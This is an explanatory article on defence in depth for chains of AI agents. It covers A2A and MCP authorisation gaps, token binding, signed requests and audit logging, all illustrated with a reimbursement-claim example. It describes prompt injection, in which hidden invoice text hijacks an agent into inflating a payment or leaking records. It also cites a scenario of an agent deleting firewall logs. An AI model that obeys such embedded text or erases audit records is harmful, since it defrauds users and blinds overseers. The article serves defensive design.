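# Defence in depth for chains of AI agents: authentication, output validation and audit logging at each hop

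## What is a chain of agents, and what can go wrong between its links?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose the steps a task needs and then carries them out. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. By itself, an LLM only produces text. An agent adds tools, such as an email account or a payment system, that let this text have effects in the world, along with outside sources of data, a memory and some way of planning. This is roughly the definition in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together. The agencies add that agents work towards loosely specified goals without continuous human supervision, and that some of them create further agents for parts of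 a job.

An AI agent can do only what its tools and permissions allow. A hospital's agent can open the hospital's records and an insurer's agent can approve a payment, but neither organisation is likely to let the other's agent into its own systems, so it is simpler for one agent to ask the other. Several such requests in a row form an agent chain, in which each agent passes work to the next and the last acts on a tool or a record. A hop is one handover in the chain, from an agent to another agent or a tool. The principal is the person or organisation whose authority the chain acts on. Delegation means passing on that authority in a way that keeps both the principal and the agent acting for it visible.

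Companies build agents with different models, platforms and tools, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes, and often with different frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. A chain is heterogeneous if its agents run on different frameworks, clouds or organisations' systems. Engineers who tried to connect such agents had to write custom code for each pairing, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Connecting ten mutually incompatible agents to one another would require custom code for 45 pairs.

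Two protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) are meant to remove this work. Agents use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to send tasks to each other and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools and read data. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, makes the same distinction and adds that A2A treats the agent receiving the task as opaque. The caller sees a public description of that agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's model, memory, tools or plan.

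How widely companies use the two protocols is less clear than their backers suggest. Developers download MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use of A2A in insurance, finance and supply chains, but the 150 organisations in its title support A2A and do not necessarily use it. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counts five A2A users among 22 AI firms. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists more than half a dozen rival protocols.

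Two organisations can share a message format without having a common way to identify each other's programs. A program identifies itself with a credential from an issuing authority, and the credential is useful only to systems that accept that authority. A trust domain is a set of systems that accept identities issued by the same authority. In SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs identities, a trust domain may be a whole organisation, a department or a single environment, and each domain has its own issuing authority and keys. A hospital and an insurer will normally be separate trust domains. The insurer's systems cannot check an identity issued by the hospital's authority until they have that authority's public keys and the insurer has a reason to rely on those keys.

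### A claim for EUR 120

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) devised a small workflow with all of these parts. A user wants EUR 120 back for a medical treatment. A client program takes the request and starts the workflow. The patient agent, which holds the details of the user's claim and insurance cover, writes an authorisation that sets out the maximum amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment and permitted action. The hospital agent validates the claim and passes it to the insurance agent, which decides. Donno and colleagues used invented patient data, fixed the path in advance and ran their tests on a single computer.

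Suppose the patient agent runs on the framework LangGraph in Google's cloud, the hospital agent on another framework, CrewAI, in Microsoft's cloud, and the insurance agent in Amazon's cloud, and that the insurance agent pays approved claims by calling the insurer's payment system through MCP. The chain then has four hops: client to patient agent, patient agent to hospital agent, hospital agent to insurance agent, and insurance agent to payment system.

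*Internet of Agentic AI* (2026) sketches a longer medical workflow, in which a patient's case passes between agents at a clinic, an imaging centre, a specialist hospital, an insurance and pharmacy platform and a telehealth provider. Some of these agents run in the cloud. However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a medical claim that ends in a payment is neither.

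The weak point is the insurance agent's limited view of the chain. The hospital agent calls it directly, but the authority for the claim came from the user, two hops further back. Donno and colleagues point out that confirming who is calling does not show that the request stays within what the user allowed. A valid authorisation also does not show that the program presenting it is entitled to use it.

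### Four ways for the claim to go wrong

A program may contact the insurance agent and falsely claim to be the hospital agent. The usual safeguard is an access token, a usually short-lived credential that shows what the caller may do. A token should also be issued for a single service, called its audience, and only that service should accept it. A token for the hospital's record system is then useless at the insurer. But anyone who holds one of the simplest tokens can use it, including a thief. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance attributes such thefts to organisations leaving keys and tokens unchanged, sharing them among several agents or protecting them poorly. Monitoring may not help much, because detection systems look for departures from normal behaviour, and a thief using a trusted agent's identity can look normal for quite a while.

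**A genuine agent enlarges the request.** The hospital agent is authentic and its token is valid, but it passes on a claim for EUR 9000, perhaps because of a bug or a dishonest operator. The insurance agent can identify its caller correctly and still pay 75 times what the user asked for. The hospital agent has broken the rule of attenuation, under which authority may shrink but never grow as it is passed on. Donno and colleagues made their hospital agent do this, and the insurance agent accepted the claim.

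Three cryptographic tools are relevant to this failure, and they are easy to confuse because each attaches a short string of data to a message.

A public hash function *H* turns an authorisation *A* of any length into a short value, the hash *H(A)*. Changing the amount in *A* from 120 to 9000 produces a completely different hash. The insurer computes the hash of the text it received and compares it with the hash it was given. But computing a hash requires no secret, so a hospital agent that changes the amount can also compute a matching hash. The comparison is useful only if the original hash reaches the insurer in a form the hospital agent cannot replace.

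A shared-key authentication code, or HMAC, is computed from a message *m* and a secret key *K*. The sender attaches HMAC*<sub>K</sub>*(*m*) to the message, and only someone who holds *K* can compute or check it. An outsider who alters the amount therefore cannot produce a matching code. But because the same key is used to produce and check codes, if the patient, hospital and insurance agents all hold *K*, a valid code shows only that one of the three made it, not which one.

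With a digital signature, the signer keeps a private key that makes signatures and publishes a matching public key that can only check them. If the patient agent signs the authorisation for EUR 120, the hospital agent can check that signature but cannot make a new one for EUR 9000. It also matters who signs which message. If the insurance agent receives only the hospital agent's signature on the hospital agent's own message, it can tell who sent the EUR 9000 claim but not what the user approved.

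**Text that a genuine agent reads can hijack it.** Suppose the hospital agent opens an invoice containing hidden white-on-white text that tells it to change the amount and the bank account. This is prompt injection: text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. David C's December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. An LLM cannot keep instructions separate from data the way a database can. It receives its instructions and the invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next.

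A hijacked agent keeps its valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. Its token still works and its signatures are genuine, because a signature shows which key signed a message, not why. The attacker doesn't need to change the claim amount. The hidden line could tell the agent to attach the patient's full medical file to a correct claim for EUR 120, or to copy the line into the notes that the insurance agent reads. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance includes a scenario of the second kind, in which a malicious tool feeds instructions to one agent and the attack spreads because other agents trust what that agent sends.

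Security engineers have long called the underlying pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one a given action relied on.

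The insurance agent is in much the same position, because it has its own permission to order payments and acts on requests from callers who lack that permission. David C argues that the LLM case is worse than the compiler's, because programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but an LLM is "inherently confusable", so its owners can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

**Nobody can say afterwards who changed the amount.** The insurer pays EUR 9000 and the user objects. The insurer's log contains a properly authenticated request for EUR 9000 from the hospital agent. The hospital's log also records EUR 9000 as the amount received from the patient agent, but the patient agent's log records EUR 120. At least one record is wrong, and each organisation wrote its own log and could have edited it since. Even logs that nobody has edited can mislead. In a procurement scenario from the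 Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an attacker takes over a tool that an agent uses and approves payments under the agent's identity, so the log entries look legitimate and delay detection. In another scenario, a single request tells an agent with excessive permissions to install a security patch and delete the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

### Several layers instead of one

Defence in depth means placing several safeguards in an attacker's way, so that if one fails, the others may still stop the attack. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, a collection of official definitions, includes Oman's definition of the term as multiple layers of security that guard against the failure of a single component. The glossary entry *defense-in-depth* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes people and operating procedures among the barriers, as well as technology.

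A chain of agents can have three layers of defence at every hop: authentication, output validation and audit logging. Authentication establishes who is calling and with what authority, and is meant to stop impostors and requests that exceed the caller's authority. Output validation checks what an agent or tool sends before the next one uses it, and is aimed at hijacked agents, which can still pass authentication. Audit logging records what each agent received, sent and did. It doesn't stop a wrong payment, but it should let an investigator find the hop at which the amount changed from 120 to 9000. An organisation can build these controls into each agent or put them in a gateway, a server in front of agents or tools that checks and records every call.

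All three work on one hop at a time, but the user is concerned with the whole chain. The insurance agent needs an end-to-end guarantee, which is a property the last party can verify about the origin without trusting the parties in between. For the reimbursement claim, that would be proof that this user approved this payment of at most EUR 120 to this beneficiary, and it would have to hold even if the hospital agent were lying. A2A and MCP do not provide this guarantee on their own.

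## What do the agent protocols guarantee, and where do their guarantees stop?

When the hospital agent sends a claim to the insurance agent, an encrypted connection keeps outsiders from reading or changing the claim on the way. But the encryption on each connection ends at the agent that receives the message. The hospital agent has the claim in readable form and can write anything into the next message. In a chain of four hops, any of the three agents in the middle could change the amount claimed, even if every connection is perfectly secured.

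*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes the same problem for computer networks. Its main example is a file sent from one computer to another. The network may damage the file, but so may a faulty disk, a memory error or a crash at either end. Even a perfect network would remove only one of these causes, so the receiving computer would still have to check the whole file. It could compute a checksum, a short value derived from the file's contents, and compare it with the one the sender stored. With that check in place, the network's own checks mostly reduce the time spent on repeat transmissions. The paper concludes that only the applications at the two ends can make such a function complete.

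They also reported a case from MIT, where gateways joined several local networks and a checksum protected the data on each hop between them. Programmers assumed from this that the network was reliable. Then one gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once per million bytes while copying data internally. The swap happened after the gateway verified the incoming checksum and before it computed the outgoing one, so both checksums were correct. Source files of an operating system passed through this gateway many times, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts.

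A hospital agent that turns EUR 120 into EUR 9000 is much like the faulty gateway, with two differences. First, agents are supposed to add to what they receive, whereas a file should arrive exactly as it left. The hospital agent adds confirmation of the treatment, so the insurance agent can't just compare the claim with the user's first message. The user's authorisation, however, must arrive unchanged. Second, a hijacked agent changes things on purpose and can recompute a plain checksum to match.

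### Five properties of an end-to-end guarantee

For the reimbursement claim, the guarantee comes down to five properties.

1. Verifiable origin: the insurance agent can check that the authority came from this user, although the hospital agent delivered the claim.
2. Unaltered authority: the maximum amount, the beneficiary and the permitted action arrive exactly as the user set them.
3. Authority that only shrinks: the hospital agent may add a restriction, such as a lower limit of EUR 100, but cannot loosen one.
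4. Freshness: the authorisation has not expired, the user has not withdrawn it, and the insurer has not already paid on it.
5. A complete record: an investigator can later reconstruct every handover and would notice a missing or altered entry.

The second and third properties are compatible if each agent adds its restrictions to the original authorisation instead of rewriting it. Let *A*<sub>0</sub> be the set of actions the user allowed, and *R<sub>i</sub>* the set of actions that the restrictions of agent *i* still permit. After *n* agents the remaining authority is

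*A<sub>n</sub>* = *A*<sub>0</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ *R<sub>n</sub>*

An intersection never contains more than the sets it came from, so *A<sub>n</sub>* cannot exceed *A*<sub>0</sub>. But this helps the insurance agent only if it can verify *A*<sub>0</sub> and every restriction for itself.

### A2A checks the caller and leaves the rest to the developer

A2A reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, so it has an interest in finding gaps in A2A, but most of the gaps it describes are easy to confirm in the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

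Section 7 of the specification treats agents as ordinary business applications and relies on existing web security. Production systems must encrypt their connections (7.1), and an agent must authenticate every incoming request according to the requirements in its Agent Card (7.4). The card is a public description of the agent, which the agent's owner may sign. Its fields for authentication requirements are optional, so an agent that declares none may be able to serve anonymous callers and still comply.

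Even strict authentication identifies only the caller. A2A messages have no standard field for the person on whose behalf the caller acts. The ROLE_USER value in their role field only marks a message as going from the client to the server. The hospital agent's claim is therefore labelled ROLE_USER when it reaches the insurance agent, even though no person wrote it.

A2A's firmest rule on authorisation, in Section 13.1, requires an agent to check authorisation on every operation and show callers only the tasks they may see. The agent must do this check before any database query that could reveal that a task exists. This stops a dentist's agent from reading the hospital's claims by guessing task numbers.

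But section 13.1 of A2A leaves each agent to define who may do what, and section 7.5 calls the authorisation logic "implementation-specific". The agent may consider the skill requested, the action attempted, its data policies or the caller's OAuth scopes. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing access tokens, and a scope is a named permission in such a token. An insurance agent would conform to A2A whether it compared every claim with an authorisation signed by the user or accepted any claim from any hospital under contract.

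Existing software leaves developers a lot to decide. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) reports that the A2A toolkit for Java gained an interface for per-user task authorisation only in version 1.1.0. Developers still have to supply the rules. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists two alternative scopes for following a task's updates, one for the whole cloud platform and one for a single product. Neither scope specifies a task or skill, although Google may apply finer rules behind the interface.

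### An agent can ask for permission, but A2A does not define the answer

Suppose the insurance agent may approve claims of up to EUR 100 by itself. For a larger claim, it can pause, move its task to the state TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED and attach a message explaining what it needs. The hospital agent may then obtain the approval itself. Because it is working on a task for the patient agent, section 7.6.2 also lets it move its own task to the same state and pass the request back. The patient agent can then do the same, so that the request reaches the client program and the user.

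A2A does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation" of the decision or credential that comes back, according to section 7.6.4 of the specification's working draft, which AGNTCY quotes. If the user presses "approve", the protocol doesn't specify whether the approval covers EUR 120 or any amount, whether it lasts five minutes or a year, or how the user could withdraw it. The agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension to A2A has to define these details.

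The draft does forbid an agent from treating the change of state as permission for anything. It also forbids the agent from assuming that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages in the same task, unless the developer, issuer or extension has provided for that. Ghumare also describes these two shortcuts in the second part of his guide to A2A.

The question may also change on its way back to the user, because each agent writes its own explanation and section 7.6.2 does not require the hospital agent to repeat the insurance agent's wording. The insurance agent might ask for approval of EUR 9000 while the user reads a request about EUR 120. The user's approval would be genuine, but for a different payment. To prevent this, the credential would have to state the amount, and the user would have to see that amount on a screen that no intermediate agent controls.

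Section 7.6.3 of the A2A specification recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that asked for it. A credential returned inside A2A messages is exposed to every agent it passes through, so the specification recommends binding it to the requesting agent and encrypting anything sensitive. Some products do send credentials in messages. For example, MuleSoft, which sells integration software, documents an A2A policy that reads a second access token from the message itself. The A2A project has also begun work on a common format, the *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), which was still experimental in May 2026.

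### A2A messages do not name the operation

Many organisations use a policy engine, a program that checks each request against written rules and allows or refuses it. An insurer might want a rule that lets the hospital agent check a patient's coverage but not approve a payment. At an A2A hop, the policy engine has no operation name to check against this rule.

An A2A message contains a role, content, a list of extensions, references to related tasks, free-form metadata, and identifiers for the message, task and conversation. None of these standard fields names the skill that the caller wants to use. The Agent Card lists the agent's skills, and each skill can have its own security requirements. For a request such as "Please deal with the attached invoice", the receiving agent has to work out from the content which skill is meant. If it leaves this to its language model, text hidden in the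 invoice can influence which security rule applies.

MCP is better in this respect, because a tool call always names the tool. Since the 2026 revision, requests over HTTP (the protocol web browsers use) must carry the operation and the tool name in two headers, Mcp-Method and Mcp-Name. According to Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026), a gateway can read these headers without opening the rest of the request, and servers reject a request whose headers and content don't match. A gateway can therefore block a tool called "pay_claim" for some callers. But the tool name is the same whether the payment is EUR 120 or EUR 9000, so to catch a payment of the wrong amount, the gateway has to read the arguments and know what the user allowed.

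AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the caller declares the skill, actions and resources it intends to use. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, since otherwise a caller could give itself new ones by declaring them. The receiving agent would still have to compare the declaration with the work it was asked to do. This would catch a hospital agent that declares a coverage check and then requests a payment, but not one that declares a payment of EUR 9000 and has the insurer's general permission to submit such claims. AGNTCY's example is only an illustration, and no such extension was registered when AGNTCY published the example in August 2026.

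Without the extension, the authentication and access checks of sections 7.4 and 13.1 still apply at the A2A hop in AGNTCY's example, but the hop enforces no standard limit on what the caller asks for. AGNTCY's claim that the hop "enforces nothing" is therefore too strong.

A2A is also weak on the last two properties, freshness and a complete record. If the hospital agent's connection fails just after it sends the claim, it may send the claim again. Section 3.3.1 allows the insurance agent to detect the duplicate by its message identifier but doesn't require it to. The sender chooses this identifier, so a dishonest hospital agent can resend the same claim with a new one. Section 3.7 lets each agent decide which messages to keep in a task's history, so the history may legitimately omit the message that asked for EUR 9000.

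### MCP went from no authorisation to strict checks on each connection

The first revision of MCP, from November 2024, had no rules for authorisation. The second, from March 2025, added rules based on OAuth. They involve an MCP server that offers tools, an MCP client that calls them, and an authorisation server that issues access tokens, after asking the user where necessary. In the example, the insurance agent is the client and the insurer's payment system is the server.

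In June 2025 the project began requiring each MCP server to publish a document naming its authorisation server, whereas clients could previously fall back on fixed default addresses, as the identity company Descope explains. Clients also had to name the MCP server they wanted a token for. WorkOS (2026), another identity vendor, finds that guides and implementations still often omit this step and the matching check on the server.

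According to WorkOS, the fifth and largest revision came out on 28 July 2026 and was still current in September. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces the revision's stricter requirements to earlier failures in which servers mixed up the intended audiences of tokens or became confused deputies.

One of the new rules deals with mix-up attacks. An MCP client often works with many servers, which may have different authorisation servers. An attacker who controls one authorisation server can try to make the client hand over a login code issued by an honest one. If a response names its issuer, the client must now compare that issuer with the one it expected. The other changes concern how clients register, find authorisation servers, store credentials and request tokens. All these changes are sensible, but they only make a single connection safer. *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026),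 from the security vendor Tigera, points out that delegation and audit remain outside the specification.

#### How audience validation works

To call the payment system, the insurance agent asks the authorisation server for a token and includes the payment system's address in the "resource" field. The authorisation server issues a token with this address as its audience. The insurance agent presents the token with every request, and the payment system checks that the token is valid, that it has not expired and that the audience is its own address. The last check stops a token stolen from another service.

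Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the "resource" field binds a token to its audience only where the authorisation server supports it. Clients must send the field regardless. An MCP server must reject a token that doesn't name it as the audience, unless it can confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it.

A client can also gain more authority later. If its token lacks a scope, the MCP server can refuse the call and name the missing scope, and the client can then request a new token that adds it to the earlier scopes. The authorisation server must approve the request, so this is not a flaw in a single connection. But the procedure does not compare the larger set of scopes with what a user several hops back allowed.

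#### Why a server must not pass on the token it receives

If the payment system has to call a bank to make the transfer, MCP requires it to act as a client of the bank and use a separate token from the bank's authorisation server. MCP forbids the easier option of forwarding the token received from the insurance agent, a practice known as token passthrough.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several good reasons why the payment system and the bank should not accept the same token. If they did, an attacker who broke into the payment system could use the tokens collected there at the bank. The insurance agent could also go directly to the bank and avoid any limits or checks in the payment system. Investigations would be harder because the bank's log could show an identity other than the payment system's, even though the payment system made the call. The bank might also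 trust a token because it assumed the payment system had checked it, when the payment system had only passed it along.

However, the ban limits what the bank can check. The token the bank receives shows that the payment system may order transfers, but it normally contains nothing about the user, the EUR 120 limit or the agents that handled the claim. If the payment system accepts an inflated claim, the bank receives a valid token with a request for EUR 9000 and cannot detect the problem. In Hardy's terms, the ban stops the payment system from using its caller's authority as if it were its own, but the bank can still check only one of the two authorities involved.

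Sometimes the second token does represent the user. If an MCP server gives someone access to their own calendar at another company, that person can log in there and approve the access. The user in the insurance example can't do this because they have no account with the insurer's bank.

Relaxing the ban for this reason would be a mistake. A forwarded access token would be poor evidence anyway, because it shows what a client may do at one service but usually not which payment a user approved. The bank needs separate evidence of the user's permission. This could be a signed authorisation sent with the request, or a new token naming both the user and the agent, which an authorisation server can issue in exchange for the old one. MCP's rule allows both options, but its core specification doesn't require either.

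#### All of this is optional

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes authorisation "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". An implementation that communicates over HTTP should follow the specification's authorisation rules, while one that runs as a local program should get its credentials from its environment. A payment server that accepts calls from anyone could therefore conform to MCP. If a server does support authorisation, it must check that each access token was issued for that server.

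A2A is stricter than MCP because it requires authorisation checks on every operation. MCP has an official extension for long-running tasks. According to the security company Mindgard, a proposal called SEP-2663 changed a similar rule from a recommendation to a requirement, so that servers would have to check every task-related request, but the specification published in July 2026 omits that sentence. MCP's security guidance partly fills this gap. It says that servers that implement authorisation must verify all incoming requests and must not accept knowledge of an identifier as proof of who is calling.

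MCP does little more than A2A to ensure that requests are fresh or that logs are reliable. Authorisation servers should issue short-lived tokens to limit the damage if one is stolen, but a token valid for ten minutes may work for any number of payments in that time. The 2026 revision standardised the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, so that engineers can follow one request through several systems. These identifiers help match log entries, but they don't prove that the entries are accurate or complete.

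The table rates what each protocol guarantees without extensions or additional rules from the developer. "One hop" means the guarantee covers only a single connection.

| Property | A2A v1.0 | MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable origin | One hop: the agent authenticates its caller, not the original user | One hop, if the server uses authorisation: the token may represent a user who approved this client |
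| Unaltered authority | No: there is no standard form for the user's authorisation | One hop, if the server uses authorisation: the issuer sets the scopes and audience, and the token must not travel further |
| Authority that only shrinks | No: each agent sets its own rules | No: nothing links the limits of one token to those of the next |
| Freshness | No: detecting duplicates is optional, and the lifetime of an approval is undefined | Partly: tokens should expire soon, but may be reused until then |
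| Complete record | No: an agent may leave messages out of the history | No: standard trace fields help to match entries, but don't show that the record is complete |

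## How does an agent know who is calling it?

A2A requires the insurance agent to authenticate whoever sends it a claim, but the insurer chooses the method. The options range from a password-like string to a cryptographic identity issued by the platform that runs the hospital agent. They differ mainly in what an impostor would have to steal. All of them identify only the direct caller, which here is the hospital agent.

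### From a shared key to a program the platform vouches for

The simplest method is an API key, a long random string that the insurer gives to the hospital. The hospital agent sends the key with every request, and the insurance agent looks it up in a list. A match shows only that the caller knows the string. As NIST's *Back to the Future* points out, any person or program that gets hold of an API key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An API key also tends to give access to everything the service offers.

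Like an API key, a bearer token, the simplest kind of access token, works for whoever presents it. It improves on an API key because the issuer can limit it to one audience, a few scopes and a short lifetime. A thief who copies a ten-minute token four minutes after it is issued can use it for the remaining six.

A token is safer if it works only with a secret that never leaves the caller. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard numbered RFC 9449, specifies such a method. The hospital agent creates a key pair and uses the private key to sign its request for a token. The authorisation server then ties the token to the matching public key. With each later request, the agent sends a newly signed proof containing the request's type and destination address, the time, a unique identifier and a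 hash of the token. The insurance agent checks the signature and confirms that the key is the one tied to the token.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce such a proof. A dishonest record server that receives a token and proof from the hospital agent can't reuse them at the insurer either, because the proof contains the record server's address. Audience checks should also prevent this, but Fett and colleagues report that many organisations have found them too cumbersome.

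A DPoP proof does not cover the request body. A compromised server along the way could change EUR 120 to EUR 9000 and the proof would still be valid. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the method simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. The client also chooses its own key, so a valid proof shows only that the caller holds the key to which the authorisation server tied the token. Whether the caller is really the hospital agent depends on how well the authorisation server checked its identity.

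Mutual TLS checks the caller's identity while the connection is being set up. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server presents a certificate, a signed document that links a name to a public key. In mutual TLS the hospital agent also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. Everything that arrives over the connection, including the amount, then comes from the holder of that key. But many organisations put a load balancer, a server that spreads requests over several machines, in front of their agents. If the TLS connection ends at the load balancer, the insurance agent behind it has to rely on what the load balancer reports about the caller.

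The hospital agent also needs a way to get its key and certificate. An administrator could copy them onto the machine by hand, but that would create another secret that could be left in a configuration file. With workload identity, the platform that runs the agent supplies them. A workload is a program running for a specific purpose, such as the hospital agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that SPIRE, software that implements the SPIFFE standard, checks properties of the running process before it issues a short-lived credential. The credential contains a name such as spiffe://hospital.example/claims-agent.

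The IETF's WIMSE group is writing standards for workload identity across several systems and clouds. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes a credential with two parts. The workload shows others a signed document containing its name and public key, and keeps the matching private key secret. The document can be a certificate for mutual TLS or a token sent in HTTP requests.

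This kind of credential is the strongest evidence of the five. It shows that the hospital's platform recognised the running program as the hospital agent. But it identifies only the process, and Otsuka and colleagues note that it does not guarantee what the process will do next.

### Signing the request itself

If the hospital agent signs each request, the insurance agent can check the amount even when the request has passed through a load balancer. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), the IETF's RFC 9421, specifies how to do this. Servers along the way may legitimately reorder headers or add their own, so the sender signs selected parts of the message rather than the whole. It lists the parts it wants to protect, writes them out in a fixed format and signs the resulting text. The receiver rebuilds that text from the request that arrived and checks the signature against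 it.

An attacker can change any part that is not on the list without breaking the signature. The standard leaves the list to each application, so the receiver has to require a sufficient one. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026), an October 2026 draft, sets out a list for calls between workloads that includes a nonce, a random value that the sender uses only once.

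Suppose the hospital agent follows this draft and sends its claim for EUR 120 at 10:00:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. It signs a text like this, with the long values replaced by descriptions:

```
"@method": POST
"@path": /claims
"@query": ?
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:[hash of the claim]:
"workload-identity-token": [the hospital agent's identity token]
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@path" "@query" "content-type"
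  "content-digest" "workload-identity-token");
  created=1796119200;expires=1796119320;nonce="k7Qm2xR9tLw4Zs8A";
  tag="wimse-workload-to-workload";
  wimse-aud="https://agent.insurer.example/claims"
```

The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970, and the signature expires after 120 seconds. The wimse-aud value is the address of the intended recipient. When the request arrives, the insurance agent makes four checks:

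1. It verifies the identity token with the hospital's public keys and takes the hospital agent's public key from it.
2. It rebuilds the text above and checks the signature with the hospital agent's key.
3. It computes the hash of the claim it received and compares it with the one in the content-digest line.
4. It confirms that the recipient address is its own, that the signature has not expired and that it has not seen the nonce before.

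The third check is necessary because the signature covers the hash, not the claim itself. Without it, an attacker could swap in a claim for EUR 9000, leave the old hash in place and pass the other three checks. If the attacker also replaces the hash, the second check fails.

An attacker might also record the whole request and send it again to get a second payment. The insurance agent would reject a copy sent at 10:01 because the nonce has already been used, and one sent at 10:03 because the signature has expired. The attacker can't change the nonce or the times without invalidating the signature, which covers both. The time limit also keeps the list of used nonces short, since the insurance agent can delete a nonce once its request has expired. At 100 requests a second, each valid for two minutes, the list would hold about 12,000 entries.

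The hospital agent can ask for a signed reply too. The insurance agent then has to repeat the request's nonce in its reply, so a server between them can't pass off the rejection of another claim as the answer to this one.

A dishonest hospital agent can resend a claim with a new nonce, just as it can with a new A2A message identifier, so the insurer also has to compare claim numbers.

### Callers with no prior relationship

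The insurer in this example already has the hospital's public keys. When an unknown agent calls, the insurer first has to find out which organisation runs it.

An A2A Agent Card can carry a digital signature, which lets a reader confirm that the card came from the domain it names. AGNTCY offers an Agent Badge, a signed credential that contains the agent's card. The issuer publishes the badge so others can verify it without a prior relationship. A separate record lists the keys for checking anything signed under that identity.

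A valid signature on a card or badge shows who published the description. Anyone can download a public card and present it, so the caller must still prove that it is the agent described by showing that it holds the agent's private key. The signature also doesn't show that the description is accurate or the agent safe. The hospital could sign a card saying that its agent carefully checks every claim, even if the agent checks none. AGNTCY treats trusting a badge's issuer as a separate decision, and an important one because organisations can also register identities they have issued to themselves.

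OAuth is harder to use between agents that haven't dealt with each other before, because someone traditionally has to register each client with an authorisation server before it can get a token. If 20 hospital agents each deal with 30 insurers, that could mean 600 registrations, each with a secret to protect.

Client ID Metadata Documents, an IETF draft, removes the need to register an agent in advance. The hospital publishes a document containing its agent's details and public keys, and the agent uses the document's web address as its client identifier. An authorisation server can fetch the document and use those keys to authenticate the agent, even if the two have had no previous contact. According to AGNTCY, MCP's July 2026 revision recommends this method where no prior registration exists.

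The authorisation server has then confirmed that the caller acts for whoever controls the web address. But a fraudster could register a domain that resembles the hospital's and pass the same test, so the insurer still needs a list of the hospitals it does business with.

### How authentication fails

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product, which the companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The attackers did not need to break into Salesforce, because the tokens were genuine. They searched the copied data for passwords and keys. Salesloft and Salesforce cut off this access on 20 August by revoking Drift's tokens.

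Binding the tokens to a key would have stopped a thief who had only the tokens. But the attackers had got into Drift's cloud environment and might have been able to use private keys stored there too. NIST says that DPoP can mitigate "many token theft scenarios".

If the private key stays in hardware that never releases it, an attacker who controls the client can sign only while the client is online. However, Fett and colleagues describe how a bank employee could get around this by preparing proofs with future dates on a bank computer and using them later on another machine. A server can prevent this by requiring every proof to include an unpredictable value that the server recently issued.

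Sharing keys among agents is a common failure. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. If the hospital's booking, billing and claims agents share a key, the insurer can't block one without blocking all three. It also can't tell from its log which of them sent a claim.

Replay protection can fail when a service runs on several servers. Suppose the insurance agent runs on four servers, each with its own list of used nonces. An attacker who captures the claim for EUR 120 could send it to the other three before it expires, and the insurer might pay EUR 480. Salowey and Sheffer acknowledge this weakness, but their draft does not require servers to share their lists. For payments, the insurer should probably also check each claim number against a single database.

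Sometimes an agent doesn't check who is calling it. Backman and colleagues warn that developers may turn off signature checks while debugging. Correctly signed requests keep working, so the developers may not notice that the checks are still off unless they also test with an invalid signature.

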